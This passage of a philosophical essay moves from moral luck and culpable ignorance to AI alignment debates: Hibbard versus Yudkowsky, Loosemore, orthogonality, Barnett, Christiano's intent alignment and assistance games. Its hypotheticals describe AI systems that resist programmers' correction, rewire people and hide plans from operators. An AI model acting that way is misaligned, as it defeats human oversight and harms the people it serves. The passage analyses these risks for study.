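Someone who wants the right thing, knows how to achieve it and does not weaken can still fail through bad luck. Immanuel Kant argued in the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785) that a good will keeps its full worth even if its greatest efforts achieve nothing. But he thought that a person with a good will uses every means in their power, so someone who merely wishes others well and does nothing about it does not have one.

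In 1976, Bernard Williams and Thomas Nagel raised a problem for Kant, known as *moral luck*. Suppose two drivers are equally careless about their brakes, and a child runs out in front of only one of them. That driver will face far more blame and a heavier punishment, although his will was no worse than the other's. If people are right to judge him more harshly, what someone is to blame for depends partly on luck. A Kantian can answer that both drivers deserve the same blame and the lucky one has escaped some of his. This answer is convincing as a judgment of their characters, since neither driver controlled where the child ran, but it is less convincing about what each of them now has to answer for.

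Rosen (1999), in *Responsibility and Moral Ignorance*, considers a scrupulous driver who injures a pedestrian through no fault of his own. Rosen follows Williams in saying that the driver may rightly feel "agent-regret", a distress at having been the one who did it, which is not the same as guilt. He adds that the victim has a moral duty to forgive the driver. These judgments apply only because the driver took care.

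### When ignorance comes from not caring

Taking care often means paying to find something out. Suppose an agent is about to do something that has a 10 per cent chance of causing other people a harm of size 100. An inspection that costs the agent 5 would reveal the harm in time to avoid it at no further cost. Let *w* be the weight that the agent gives to harm to others, where 1 means that it counts their losses as fully as its own. If it skips the inspection, the expected loss by its own reckoning is *w* × 0.1 × 100, or 10*w*. If it inspects, it loses 5 for certain. It therefore inspects only if

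$$10w > 5,\quad\text{that is, if } w > 0.5.$$

An agent with a *w* of 0.4 skips the inspection, and one time in ten somebody gets hurt. The agent can then truthfully say that it did not know about the danger and would have acted differently if it had, since avoiding the harm would have required no sacrifice and only a little concern. The honest Sinister could have said the same about the crash study. But his ignorance had nothing to do with how much he valued human life, whereas this agent stayed ignorant because it did not value other people's safety enough to give up 5 for the inspection.

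An agent with good values can also skip the inspection if it underestimates the risk. The table compares both agents with one that has neither fault.

| Agent | Chance of harm it assumes | Weight on others' harm | Expected loss it counts | Inspects? | Inspects after learning that the chance is 10%? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Informed and caring | 10% | 1 | 10 | Yes | Yes |
| Misinformed | 4% | 1 | 4 | No | Yes |
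| Uncaring | 10% | 0.4 | 4 | No | No |

An observer could distinguish the misinformed agent from the uncaring one by telling both the true risk and seeing which one inspects. Announcing the inspection's result would not work, because both would then avoid the harm. Lowering the cost of inspection to 3 would also prevent the harm without revealing which agent was uncaring, because both would inspect even though the uncaring one cared no more than before.

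### Rosen's regress

In her classic 1983 discussion of culpable ignorance, Holly Smith used the term *benighting act* for an act or omission that leaves someone unaware that what they do later is wrong. Skipping the inspection is one example. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018) gives another. John, a new employee at a fitness centre, presses a button he thinks is a light switch. It starts a treadmill Mary is standing on, and she falls and breaks her arm. John's benighting act might have been throwing away the instruction booklet or ignoring the warning sign above the button.

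Most philosophers agree that ignorance does not fully excuse John if it is his own fault. Michael Zimmerman in 1997 and Rosen in 2004 argued that it is surprisingly hard for it to be his own fault:

1. John is to blame for an act he did out of ignorance only if he is to blame for the ignorance.
2. People cannot choose their beliefs at will, so he is to blame for the ignorance only if it resulted from an earlier act for which he is to blame, such as throwing away the booklet.
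3. He is to blame for throwing away the booklet only if he knew at the time that it was wrong. If he did not know, he must be to blame for that ignorance too, and we have to look for a still earlier act.
4. The same reasoning applies to people who know all the facts but do not know that what they are doing is wrong.

This regress ends only at an act the person did while believing it was wrong, all things considered. In Rosen's words, "the only possible locus of original responsibility is an akratic act". John probably threw the booklet away without a thought, and even if he felt guilty for a moment, nobody else could easily establish that. Rosen concludes that we are hardly ever entitled to be confident that a particular person is to blame. If Socrates were also right that nobody acts against their own judgement, Rosen's argument would imply that nobody is ever to blame for anything.

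Rosen's 1999 draft reaches this conclusion by starting from ordinary cases. Ed strays onto private land while walking in the woods, although he has been watching for signs. He could have looked up the boundaries at the municipal office, but ordinary care does not require that, so he is not to blame. He would still be blameless if someone had put a map in his backpack without telling him. Rosen then extends the excuse to a slave-owning lord in ancient Sumer, where no one had ever thought to object to slavery. The lord acted wrongly, but it would have taken a moral genius to see that.

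A later case in the draft threatens the whole distinction between values and knowledge. Bonnie pushes past a parent who is waiting in the rain with two children and takes their taxi. She later explains that she knew the taxi was theirs and she had no right to it, but didn't much care. Rosen redescribes her as ignorant of how much weight other people's interests deserve, which would make a low *w* a false belief.

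Even so, Bonnie's ignorance differs in kind from Ed's. A signpost would have turned Ed back, but Bonnie already had every relevant fact about the taxi. In Rosen's story, she has also considered the arguments for morality from Plato to Kant and finds them unconvincing. If her fault is a false belief, the usual remedies of information and argument will not correct it.

### Replies to Rosen

In a 2008 reply to Rosen, William FitzPatrick argued that people can be to blame for their ignorance even if it did not begin with a wrong they knowingly committed. His example is Mr Potter, a ruthless businessman who sincerely thinks his methods are acceptable. FitzPatrick holds Potter responsible for his ignorance if arrogance, laziness or incuriosity kept him from learning better when he had the ability and opportunity to do so. Neil Levy objects that Potter does not see these vices as vices. From his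 own point of view Potter has no reason to change, so Levy thinks it unreasonable to expect him to.

Elizabeth Harman and several other philosophers reject more of the argument. They think people are to blame when their actions show too little concern for others. Ignorance of the facts usually excuses people, since someone who cares about others can still press the wrong button, but ignorance of morality does not, because failing to see that other people matter is a way of failing to care about them properly. On this view, the Sumerian lord is to blame for beating a slave, whatever he thinks about slavery.

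Philosophers would disagree about whether and why to blame the uncaring agent who skips the inspection. Rosen would excuse it if it sincerely thinks that 0.4 is the right weight and came to that opinion innocently. FitzPatrick would ask whether it could have learned better but was too lazy or arrogant to do so. Harman would find fault with the low weight itself. Alexander Guerrero would blame the agent if it even suspected that skipping the inspection might be wrong, because he thinks that people who are unsure whether a harmful act is permissible should not do it.

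Critics of Harman's approach object that it is unfair to blame people who could not reasonably have been expected to do better. That may be right, but the objection is about what wrongdoers deserve, and someone can have bad values without deserving blame for them. Rosen supposes that a virus rewired Bonnie's brain shortly before she took the taxi. If so, it may be wrong to resent her, but it would still be a mistake to trust her with other people's interests.

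People also blame one another for failures that do not come from bad values. In a case from George Sher, Alessandra leaves the family dog in a hot car while she collects her children from school, which has never taken long. This time she spends hours sorting out a case of misbehaviour and unfair punishment and forgets the dog, which collapses from the heat. Sher thinks she is to blame, although she bears the dog no ill will and had no reason to expect the delay. Levy and Matthew Talbert suspect that people who share this intuition are inferring from the bad result that she did not care enough. But a 2019 study by Samuel Murray and colleagues found that ordinary people held someone responsible for forgetting mainly because the person had had a fair opportunity to remember, and that how much the person cared mattered less. An alarm on Alessandra's phone could have saved the dog without making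 her care about it any more.

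## Would a machine clever enough to be dangerous know better than to do harm?

If Socrates was right that wrongdoing always comes from ignorance, a sufficiently intelligent machine ought to be safe, because it would know better. More people who write about artificial intelligence have supported a narrower argument, that a machine clever enough to be dangerous would at least understand what its makers meant, so it would not do something terrible through a silly misreading of its goal. The computer scientist Bill Hibbard argued with Yudkowsky about this for years.

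### Hibbard's proposal and the smiley faces

In *Super-intelligent Machines*, Hibbard (2001) proposed giving machines emotions to guide them instead of laws to obey. Engineers would first build simple machines that learned to recognise happiness and unhappiness in people's faces, voices and body language. They would then hard-wire what these machines had learned into more intelligent machines as innate values. Human happiness would reward the intelligent machine and unhappiness would punish it. It would also learn to predict the future, and would do whatever it predicted would make people happy. In the expected utility rule, the happiness recogniser supplies the utilities (U) and the machine's predictions supply the probabilities (P).

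Yudkowsky objected on a mailing list in 2003 that quintillions of tiny mannequins would satisfy such a machine just as well. Hibbard (2003) answered that an intelligent mind builds a model of the world that would connect human happiness with family, food, freedom and friends. He said that he enjoyed hearing happiness in his wife's voice but had never thought of replacing her with a doll and a tape recording. But he knew that a recording could reproduce the sound. He preferred his wife to a recording because he also cared about her, and a machine that valued only the sound could know everything he knew and still choose the recording.

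The argument resumed in 2006, when Yudkowsky circulated a draft of his chapter for Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008). The chapter tells a story, possibly apocryphal, about US Army researchers who trained a neural network to spot camouflaged tanks. They took 100 photographs of tanks among trees and 100 of trees alone, and trained the network on half of them. The network classified the other half perfectly, but did no better than chance in the Pentagon's own tests. The researchers had photographed the tanks on cloudy days and the empty forest on sunny ones, so the network had learned to recognise the weather.

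Yudkowsky asked whether a network trained on smiling human faces would also count a tiny picture of a smiley face as a smile. If it would, a superintelligent machine with that network as its values might fill the galaxy with microscopic smileys. The machine would seem to work well at first, because while it is weak it can get smiles only by pleasing people. Suppose it gains 1 point for everything it counts as a smile and loses 1 for every frown. At first, the best it can do is please its ten programmers, which scores 10. Once it can make a trillion smileys, people's reactions barely affect its score. It would score 992 billion even if eight billion people frowned in horror, but only 8 billion if it just made all of them smile.

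### Telling things apart and classifying them

In *Reply to AIRisk*, Hibbard (2006) called it contradictory to assume that a machine could be intelligent enough to control the galaxy yet too unintelligent to tell a smiley face from a human one. He wrote that even simple networks could learn the difference. He had already told Yudkowsky by email that anyone able to build a superintelligence could also build a recogniser more accurate than a person (Hibbard, 2006).

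Yudkowsky (2006) replied that a neural network the size of a galaxy would have made the same mistake about the tanks if the researchers had trained it on the same photographs. The mistake looks stupid only to someone who knows that the researchers wanted to detect tanks. In a second email, Yudkowsky (2006) imagined researchers who wanted to sort sunny days from cloudy ones and were dismayed to find that their network had learned to detect tanks. He agreed that a superintelligence could easily tell a smiley from a smiling person. Pictures of the two are enough for that, but they don't show whether both should count as smiles.

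A count of the possibilities makes this clearer. In *Magical Categories* (2008), Yudkowsky considers black-and-white images 256 pixels on a side. There are 2<sup>65,536</sup> such images, and the number of ways to divide them into smiles and non-smiles is 2 raised to *that* number. An image of two pixels by two is easier to work with. There are 16 possible images and therefore 2<sup>16</sup>, or 65,536, ways to divide them. Suppose a trainer labels ten of the images. The number of divisions that agree with every label is

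$$2^{16-10} = 2^{6} = 64.$$

Each of the six remaining images counts as a smile in 32 of these divisions and not in the other 32. The labels therefore don't help the program classify a new image unless it already favours some divisions, such as simpler ones. Computer scientists call this preference its *inductive bias*. If the program's bias differs from the trainer's, it cannot discover the difference by thinking harder about the ten labelled images.

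On this view, the machine's intelligence helps it reach its goal but does not improve the classifier that defines that goal. The machine can know that a smiley is not a person and that its programmers would be appalled, and it can use this knowledge to keep them from interfering.

Hibbard (2006) had a better answer than the charge of contradiction. People largely agree about how to classify things, including that a microscopic smiley is not a human being. He argued that a sufficiently intelligent mind will learn to classify things as people do if its learning is rewarded for agreeing with them. He had already changed his proposal along these lines in 2004. One part of the machine would keep learning to recognise happiness, with people's agreement as its reward, and another part would learn to act in ways that produced what the first part recognised as happiness. Yudkowsky thought the same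 problem would recur, because the machine might count tiny loudspeakers chirping "Yes! Good job!" as people agreeing with it. Hibbard's argument assumes that the machine already has the goal of agreeing with people. Intelligence would help it achieve that goal, but someone would first have to give it the goal and get the details right.

Hibbard may well have been right about the smiley face, since a recogniser that had seen enough examples might reject it. But Yudkowsky's objection does not depend on the recogniser accepting smiley faces. He wrote in *Magical Categories* that even if the recogniser accepted every genuine human smile and nothing else, a powerful machine could wire a person's face into a permanent smile and start making copies.

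In *The Error in My 2001 VisFiles Column*, Hibbard (2012) conceded something similar. By 2008 he wanted machines to value people's "long-term life satisfaction", and he now accepted that a machine with this goal would modify people to make them easier to satisfy. He still rejected the claim about smiley faces, and said that his admission made it moot. But the error he admitted supports Yudkowsky's side more strongly than the smiley-face example does. The modified people might really be satisfied, in which case the machine would have correctly recognised satisfaction and predicted how to produce it.

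### Philosophical and technical failure

Yudkowsky's 2008 chapter loosely divides failures to build a friendly AI into two categories. In a *philosophical failure*, the builders try to build the wrong thing, so nobody would benefit even if they succeeded. In a *technical failure*, the system does not work the way its builders think it does. He counts the smiley case as a technical failure because Hibbard's aim was for people to be happy, and the fault lay in what the code would do.

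His example of philosophical failure is an AI whose programmers make it bring about communism, or whichever political system they favour. The first communists wanted workers to have better lives and predicted that communism would provide them. A well-built AI can revise an empirical belief like that prediction. If programmers before Copernicus had somehow understood inference well enough to build such an AI, it could have discovered for itself that the Earth goes round the Sun, even if they believed otherwise. But an AI whose programmers made communism its goal, instead of the better lives communism was meant to provide, has no reason to reconsider when the workers end up worse off.

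Both terms describe the builders' mistakes, which may differ from what is wrong with the machine.

| What the builders do | What they are wrong about | What is wrong with the machine | Would better information correct it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teach it that the Sun orbits the Earth | Astronomy | A false belief | Yes |
| Make communism its goal | What communism does to people's lives | Wrong values | No |
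| Make its goal whatever its classifier counts as a smile | What the classifier counts | Wrong values | No |

In the last two rows, the builders are like the honest Sinisters, who want the right thing but are mistaken about how to get it. The machine they build is more like the manufacturer, because facts about human welfare would not change what it is trying to do. Yudkowsky says the border between the two categories is thin, and the error Hibbard admitted in 2012 is hard to place. One could say that satisfaction was the wrong target, or that it was a reasonable target and he failed to foresee what a machine would do to reach it.

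Yudkowsky wrote that nobody hands the machine its code to review, because the machine *is* the code. It therefore may not notice its builders' mistake and correct it. Programmers joke about an instruction called Do-What-I-Mean, and he thought that something like it might be possible with enough effort, but that it could also go wrong. If the programmers defined it as maximising their satisfaction with the code, a superintelligence might rewrite their brains until the code satisfied them completely.

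### Loosemore's contradiction

The AI researcher Richard Loosemore revived Hibbard's charge in a more general form. In *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation*, he discusses a machine, which he calls the Maverick Nanny, that sets out to maximise human pleasure and puts everyone on a dopamine drip. Most of us would take it as a sign of insanity if a person suggested forcibly rewiring everybody's brain to make them happy, so Loosemore finds it odd to attribute the same idea to a superintelligence.

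In Loosemore's main argument, a superintelligent machine would know that its concepts are imprecise, that its probabilities may be wrong and that it often has to cut its reasoning short. Its programmers would also be telling it that the dopamine plan came from a design error. To carry out the plan anyway, it would have to treat its own conclusions as beyond question, an assumption he calls the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility. It would then believe that it was fallible but act as if it were not. Such a machine would presumably have ignored inconvenient evidence before, and he doubts that it could have become superintelligent that way.

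This argument treats two kinds of error as one. A mistake in the machine's reasoning leads it away from its own goal, so it has a reason to find and correct it. But if its programmers made a mistake when they set the goal, correcting that mistake would lead the machine away from the goal it has. A reader commenting on Loosemore's essay imagined programmers who write a definition of benevolence called B001 when they would have preferred another, B002. Suppose the dopamine drip scores 100 by B001 and ordinary life scores 10, and that B002 reverses the scores. The machine may know all of this, including which definition the programmers meant, but it still uses B001 to decide whether to switch to B002. Keeping its goal leads to a score of 100 and switching leads to 10, so it keeps its goal, without ever claiming to be infallible.

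Loosemore replied that the reader was reciting the standard view, which he said his essay had already refuted. His argument about safeguards is stronger. Yudkowsky had warned that a machine designed to check its plans with its programmers might rewire their brains to make them say yes. Loosemore asks why a machine that has to ask before acting would rewire anyone's brain without asking first. A rule that required approval for every action would cover the rewiring. But somebody would still have to write that rule correctly and make the machine give it priority, because the machine's intelligence would not do either for them.

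### The genie and the seed

Rob Bensinger answered this kind of argument in his 2013 essay *The Genie Knows, but Doesn't Care*. A superintelligent genie would understand a wish better than the person who made it, but that doesn't mean it would want to grant the wish as the person intended.

Bensinger also argues that timing is a problem. He assumes that programmers begin with a *seed*, a fairly simple program that improves itself until it is superintelligent. They write the seed's utility function when neither they nor the seed fully understands human values. By the time the system understands those values, it already has goals, and those goals determine what it does with its understanding. The programmers might tell the seed to become friendly once it is clever enough to know what "friendly" means, but they would have to code that instruction too, and the seed would follow whatever definition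 they managed to write.

In a comment on *Magical Categories*, Bensinger conceded part of what Hibbard and Loosemore had said. He wrote that it may make no sense to imagine a superintelligence too dumb to understand human values, but that a seed AI could be that dumb and still program something far more intelligent. Another reader objected that this problem arises only if the designers separate the goals from the rest of the system. If they let its moral sense develop along with everything else, it might get better at ethics as it got better at physics. That is possible, but the system would need a standard for judging improvement in ethics, as experimental results provide in physics.

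### The orthogonality thesis

These replies rest on a general claim called the *orthogonality thesis*. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) states, with some caveats, that an agent could combine more or less any level of intelligence with more or less any final goal (an agent's final goals are its values). Someone has a reason to reject the thesis if they think that any clever enough mind would arrive at the true moral judgements and that moral judgements necessarily motivate those who make them.

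The thesis is about which minds are possible. It does not imply that all goals are equally likely, that the first superintelligence will probably have a bad one, or that builders could easily install whatever goal they chose. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) concludes from it only that training a very capable system does not *guarantee* that it will have any particular final goal, such as human welfare. This is enough to defeat the argument that intelligence alone would make a machine safe. Showing that a particular machine would be dangerous also requires explaining how its training would give it the wrong goal, as Yudkowsky tried to do with the smiley faces.

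*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) uses biology to argue against the thesis. Perception, learning and reasoning evolved because they helped organisms survive and flourish, so what an organism learns depends on what it needs. The paper concludes that evolved intelligence is "inherently value-laden" and that a machine that turns the Earth into paperclips is highly unrealistic, because the story assumes an absolute separation between intelligence and values. This is a reasonable argument that intelligence develops in the service of some values, but it gives less reassurance about which ones. A cat's intelligence serves a cat's values, for example, so a more intelligent cat would be more dangerous to birds.

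### Barnett's challenge

In the argument about timing, Bensinger assumed that a system would have its goals before it understood people. Language models, the programs behind chatbots, have mostly developed in the opposite order. They first learn to predict vast amounts of human writing, which contains a lot about what people value. Their developers then train them to follow instructions and behave well.

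Barnett (2023), in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, argued that this should make people more optimistic. His targets were Yudkowsky, Bensinger and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). He distinguishes between three achievements that are easy to confuse:

- A system *understands* human values if it can represent and predict them. It might still lie about them or say nothing.
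- Its builders have solved the *value identification problem* if they have a function they can consult that says how good any outcome is, about as reliably as an ordinary person would.
- The system *cares* about human values if it acts to promote them.

Barnett says that MIRI's researchers expected both the second and third achievements to be hard, and that GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, had come close to the second. People could ask it whether an outcome was good or bad and usually get a sensible answer. He does not accuse MIRI of thinking that a superintelligence would fail to understand human values.

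In *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, Yudkowsky imagines a device called the Outcome Pump, which makes whatever its user specifies come true. A user whose mother is trapped in a burning building asks for her to be as far as possible from the building's centre. The gas main explodes and throws her body into the air. Each correction to the wish leaves some other disaster possible, and Yudkowsky concludes that no wish is safe unless it includes an entire human morality. Soares wrote in 2016 that safely extracting preferences from a model of a human would be "no easy task". In a 2017 talk, he described the scene from *Fantasia* in which Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to fill a cauldron and the broom floods the room, and called it a fairly realistic picture of AI.

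MIRI's side replied that the argument had always been about what a machine would care about. Soares had long held that most of the difficulty lay in directing a powerful mind toward any chosen goal. In May 2024, Yudkowsky added a note to the essay on wishes saying that it was about the complexity of human values. He explained that this complexity matters because of what one would have to get a superintelligence to *want*, and has no bearing on what it could predict or understand. A MIRI agenda that Barnett quotes makes the same distinction with an example from evolution. People know that natural selection "intended" sex for reproduction, but knowing this does not make them disapprove of contraception.

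These positions are closer than the argument about them suggests. In *Magical Categories*, Yudkowsky wrote that the real problem in getting an AI to do what people want is "one of communication", not coercion, as novices think. He meant communicating the boundaries of categories like "good", which he thought no training data could fully mark out. That supports Barnett's view that stating the target was once thought to be a large part of the difficulty. Language models have learned many of those boundaries from training data, at least for the cases people ordinarily ask about, so this part of the problem now looks easier than it did in 2008. The problem of making an AI care about what is good remains, as Barnett agrees.

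A good function for judging outcomes would not by itself make Hibbard's design safe. A powerful machine searching for the highest-scoring outcome might find one that the function overrated, or it might change the people whose judgements the function was supposed to match. Hibbard's 2012 note describes a version of the second possibility. Barnett's standard of ordinary human judgement seems adequate for advice about familiar choices, but less clearly so when a superintelligence is searching for mistakes in that judgement among outcomes no person has ever had to judge.

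A year later, Barnett thought his wording had been careless and restated his main point in terms of behaviour. He wrote that language models usually do what the user means and do not pursue instructions rigidly to disastrous extremes. This challenge is stronger than the one about knowledge because it rests on evidence about what the models are disposed to do. That evidence counts heavily against the view that general-purpose AI would behave like Mickey's broom from the start, but less against Yudkowsky's smiley machine, because that machine was also supposed to behave well until it became powerful enough not to need people's approval.

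### Whether models act on the values they express

Researchers have since compared the values language models express with how the models act in particular situations. *Knowing But Not Doing* (2026) gave ten models and 47 people a standard questionnaire about their values and a set of everyday decisions. The models agreed closely with one another, with correlations between 0.85 and 1 on the questionnaire, while the people varied widely. On average, models and people ranked the values in much the same order. But the values a model endorsed on the questionnaire only weakly matched those expressed in its decisions.

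The same was true of the 47 human participants, which makes the result harder to interpret. They may have been weak-willed, or a general question about honesty may be a poor guide to what someone will do about a friend's bad haircut. Neither explanation requires a hidden, alien goal. The study does support Bensinger's distinction, since the systems had an accurate picture of human values but did not reliably act on it. It provides no evidence that another goal was directing their choices.

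*Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* (Rakshit, Zhang and Shen, 2026) tested whether reasoning helps models act on their stated values. In 4,941 scenarios, models stated their values, reasoned about the situation and then wrote what they would say in it. The mismatch between their stated values and what they wrote persisted even when they reasoned explicitly. The paper calls this "pseudo-deliberation", meaning reasoning that looks principled but does not produce matching behaviour. The actions in the study were lines of dialogue, so it doesn't show how large the mismatch would be when a model controls something more consequential.

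*Strangers to Themselves* (2026) examined whether a model's answers about how it will behave are reliable evidence of what it will do. Some earlier studies had found persistent gaps between stated values and behaviour, while others had found that stated values predicted behaviour in specific settings. The paper concludes that models have a theory of how AI systems in general behave, but not of how they themselves behave. This does not contradict Barnett's point about value identification, because a model can judge outcomes well without being able to predict its own conduct, but it weakens any inference from a model's good answers to its good intentions. Training a model on records of its own behaviour improved its predictions of that behaviour but also changed how it behaved.

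## If an agent misunderstands what is wanted, is the fault in its aims or its knowledge?

A language model may describe good values without acting on them. An assistant can have the opposite problem, meaning to do what someone wants but misjudging what that is. The assistant that packed the walker's bag using the wrong utilities may have used them only because it thought they were the walker's. In that case, a remark from the walker about hating wet clothes would have changed its decision. Its mistake looks like a fault in values because it was aiming at the wrong thing, but also like a fault in knowledge because it chose that aim through a false belief about what the walker wanted.

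### Christiano's definition of alignment

In 2018 the AI researcher Paul Christiano proposed calling an AI *aligned* with its operator if it is trying to do what the operator wants. He later settled on the name *intent alignment*. He compares such an AI to a human assistant who tries as hard as possible to do what an employer wants. The assistant may misunderstand an instruction, overlook a side effect, or not know that the employer would mind it. It may even build a badly motivated AI while trying to build a good one. Learning more about the employer would make the assistant more useful but no more aligned, because the definition concerns motives, not knowledge or ability.

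An agent still needs some ability to represent a person and what that person wants before it can aim to serve them, and the definition doesn't say how much. Christiano remarks that if an assistant can't recognise its operator or communicate with them, it may not be meaningful to ask whether it is aligned. A program that reads handwritten digits, for example, is useful without trying to help anyone.

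Other researchers use "alignment" more broadly. Wei Dai, a computer engineer who debated the definition with Christiano, pointed out that MIRI had used the term for the whole problem of developing advanced AI that produces good outcomes. Christiano objected that this would include learning enough physics to avoid a catastrophic experiment, which has little to do with what an AI is trying to do.

Both kinds of definition are still in use. *ConflictBench* (2026), a test of how AI systems behave when human interests conflict with their own tasks, counts an AI that wants to save someone but is "too limited or confused" as an alignment success. *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (2026) describes a conception on which an AI is aligned if it *does* what people want. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (LaCroix, 2026) treats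 an information gap between a person and a machine as a separate source of misalignment from a badly specified objective. A machine that failed because it didn't know something its operator knew could therefore be aligned in Christiano's sense and misaligned in LaCroix's.

### Wanting whatever someone wants

Christiano describes an AI that goes to the shop to buy apples because it thinks its operator likes them, when the operator really prefers oranges. The distinction between *de dicto* and *de re*, used earlier for knowledge about a safe, also applies to aims. The AI wants "whatever the operator wants" under that description (*de dicto*), but it does not want oranges, the particular thing the operator wants (*de re*). Christiano intends the *de dicto* reading, so he calls this AI aligned.

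An AI programmed to collect oranges would bring home the right fruit. Its aim would be right *de re*, but it would keep buying oranges even if the operator got tired of them. The AI with the apples would switch as soon as it learned of its mistake.

An agent with the *de dicto* aim also has a reason to ask the operator what they want. Christiano says that whether it should ask depends on how much the choice matters to the operator, how confident the agent already is, and how annoying the question would be. The agent can misjudge these things too, and fail to ask when it should.

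The phrase "what the operator wants" is less definite than the example suggests. Christiano uses it to mean an idealised version of a person's wants, and he considers it even more problematic than "trying". Suppose an operator asks for apples, having forgotten that a guest is allergic to them. The operator arguably doesn't want apples in the idealised sense, so an AI that follows the request exactly may have misunderstood the operator.

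### Shah's two ways of dividing the problem

In a comment on Christiano's essay, the AI researcher Rohin Shah described two ways to divide the work of building AI that does what people want. In the first, *definition and optimisation*, researchers define the behaviour they want and then work out how to get it. In the second, *motivation and competence*, they build a system that tries to do what people want and then make it competent enough to succeed.

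Buying apples when the operator wants oranges can be a failure of aims or of competence, depending on how the system was built. If programmers write a utility function that scores apples highly, they have defined the wrong goal, and a better optimiser will just get apples more effectively. If they build a system that tries to please its operator, buying apples is a failure of competence, and a more competent system would buy oranges.

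Shah preferred to divide the problem into motivation and competence, partly because he thought this put the most urgent difficulty into one part, motivation. That depends on whether honest mistakes do less harm than bad motives. He also noted that people can already solve the motivation part. He could imagine a person trying to help him, but not one who could work out the ideal behaviour for his goals or carry it out. The approach also leaves room for a system to interact with the people it serves, which is awkward if someone has to define the right behaviour first, and it is easier to apply to systems with limited capability. Finally, researchers had found many negative results and few positive ones by modelling AI systems as expected utility maximisers.

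Shah also listed drawbacks. "Motivation" is imprecise, whereas the other approach can use the mathematics of expected utility. Few people had worked on the motivation approach, so it was unclear whether progress was possible. Many researchers would also say that any sufficiently intelligent system will act like an expected utility maximiser, so the old problems will return, but Shah did not find that argument compelling.

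Dai added that a solution to one half of the problem may not combine with a solution to the other. Once programmers have the right utility function, they can give it to more and more powerful optimisers. If they instead solve the motivation problem with a perfect imitation of a helpful person, the imitation is only as competent as that person, and there is no obvious way to improve it. They might let it consult a superintelligent question-answering program, but the imitation could carelessly ask a question that sets the program working towards a harmful end.

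Shah called this a failure of competence, because the imitation did not foresee the result. Dai replied that it also looked like a failure of motivation, since the system as a whole was no longer trying to do what the operator wanted. Christiano answered that the combined system is not aligned in situations where the imitation would ask such questions. That seems right, but it means one part's incompetence can give the whole system a bad aim.

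### When a mistake is too large to be honest

Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematical theory of AI alignment, raised a harder problem using the example of *inverse reinforcement learning*. A program using this method observes a user's behaviour and infers the user's *reward function*, which serves as a utility function by scoring each situation or action. Suppose the program makes poor assumptions about how people behave and infers an entirely wrong reward function. We could say that it is trying to do what the user wants but is mistaken about what that is, or that it is pursuing something unrelated to what the user wants. Kosoy argued that where we draw the line between these depends on how we interpret the program, and not only on the program itself.

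Dai had asked a similar question about the size of the error. He imagined an AI that generally infers its user's wants well but misses the user's objection to "mindcrimes", which include running simulations so detailed that they contain suffering minds. Christiano counts this as a moral error by an AI that is still trying to help. Dai thought some errors must be so severe that the AI would no longer count as trying to help, but he did not know which.

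Christiano admitted that he had no formal definition. No AI will know every relevant fact about a person's preferences, he said, so any usable definition has to tolerate some mistakes, and there may be no sharp line between success and failure. But he argued that an AI that secretly plots to kill everyone is clearly not trying to do what its operator wants. It keeps the plot secret because it knows the operator would object.

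Shah replied to Kosoy that the program she described was not intent aligned, though he acknowledged that the case was fuzzy. He thought it was even clearer that the program was not *corrigible*, which roughly means open to correction by people. He said that in most cases, someone with all the information about a situation could tell whether a system was aligned.

Shah's point about correction suggests a way to tell a fault in aims from a fault in knowledge. Suppose the program infers a reward function once and then maximises it. If the user later says "I wanted oranges", the program ignores the remark. Whatever its programmers intended, it now resembles the manufacturer who votes for the dangerous side of the road, because the relevant facts don't change its goal. If the program instead treats the remark as evidence about what it should be doing, it is fair to say that it is still trying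 to help. This difference is in the program itself and doesn't depend on the size of its mistake.

It doesn't settle every case, though. A program might treat everything the user says as evidence and still be unable to reach the right conclusion. Kosoy described a possible agent that has a symbol for "true reward", defined as whatever the user truly wants, and maximises its expected value. All of the agent's errors would then be innocent mistakes. But unless its designers also built in suitable assumptions about the true reward, she wrote, "such an agent can be anything at all".

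### Assistance games

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) had proposed a design much like Kosoy's example, with the assumptions written out, in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They noticed that a robot using ordinary inverse reinforcement learning might watch someone make coffee every morning and end up wanting coffee itself. They wanted the robot instead to have one permanent objective, to maximise the person's reward, and to get better at this as it learned what the person liked.

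Their model, now usually called an *assistance game*, has two players, a human and a robot. A parameter θ represents what the human wants. The human knows θ and the robot does not, but both know a *prior*, the probabilities of the possible values of θ before any evidence arrives. Each player observes what the other does, and both receive the same reward, R, which depends on θ. Hadfield-Menell explains in an interview on AXRP (2021), a podcast about AI risk, that the players share a goal but have different information.

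If it is the robot's turn to act and there are no later moves to consider, the expected utility rule becomes

$$EU(A)=\sum_{\theta} P(\theta \mid \text{evidence})\,R(A;\theta)$$

As the robot learns, its probabilities change but R stays the same, so its misunderstandings about θ are false beliefs rather than wrong values. *Value learning*, inferring what someone wants in order to pursue it, becomes an ordinary problem of learning facts. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude that misalignment in AI comes entirely from the difference in information, since programmers who could describe the correct reward function could install it.

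The human has a reason to teach the robot because they share the same reward. In one of the paper's examples, a paperclip is worth θ and a staple is worth 1 − θ. The human makes two items, and then the robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose θ is 0.52. Someone working alone would make two paperclips, but the robot might take that as a strong preference and make 90 more, for a total value of 92 × 0.52, or about 48. If the human instead makes one paperclip and one staple to show that their values are nearly equal, the robot makes 50 of each, and the total is 51. The human gives up 0.04 on the first move to prevent a mistaken belief that would have reduced the value of the second by 3.2.

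### Coffee, tea and water

A simpler example shows how a robot's belief about what someone wants can change. Suppose a robot gives a probability of 0.9 to the person wanting coffee and 0.1 to tea. The person then takes out a small cup, which the robot thinks is four times as likely if they want tea. By Bayes' rule, which multiplies each prior probability by the likelihood of the evidence and rescales the results to add up to 1, the probability of tea becomes

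$$\frac{0.1\times 4}{0.1\times 4+0.9\times 1}=\frac{0.4}{1.3}\approx 0.31$$

Coffee is still the better guess, so a robot that has to choose now will make coffee. If the person wanted tea, the robot has made an honest mistake. A second, independent clue of the same strength would raise the probability of tea to 0.64.

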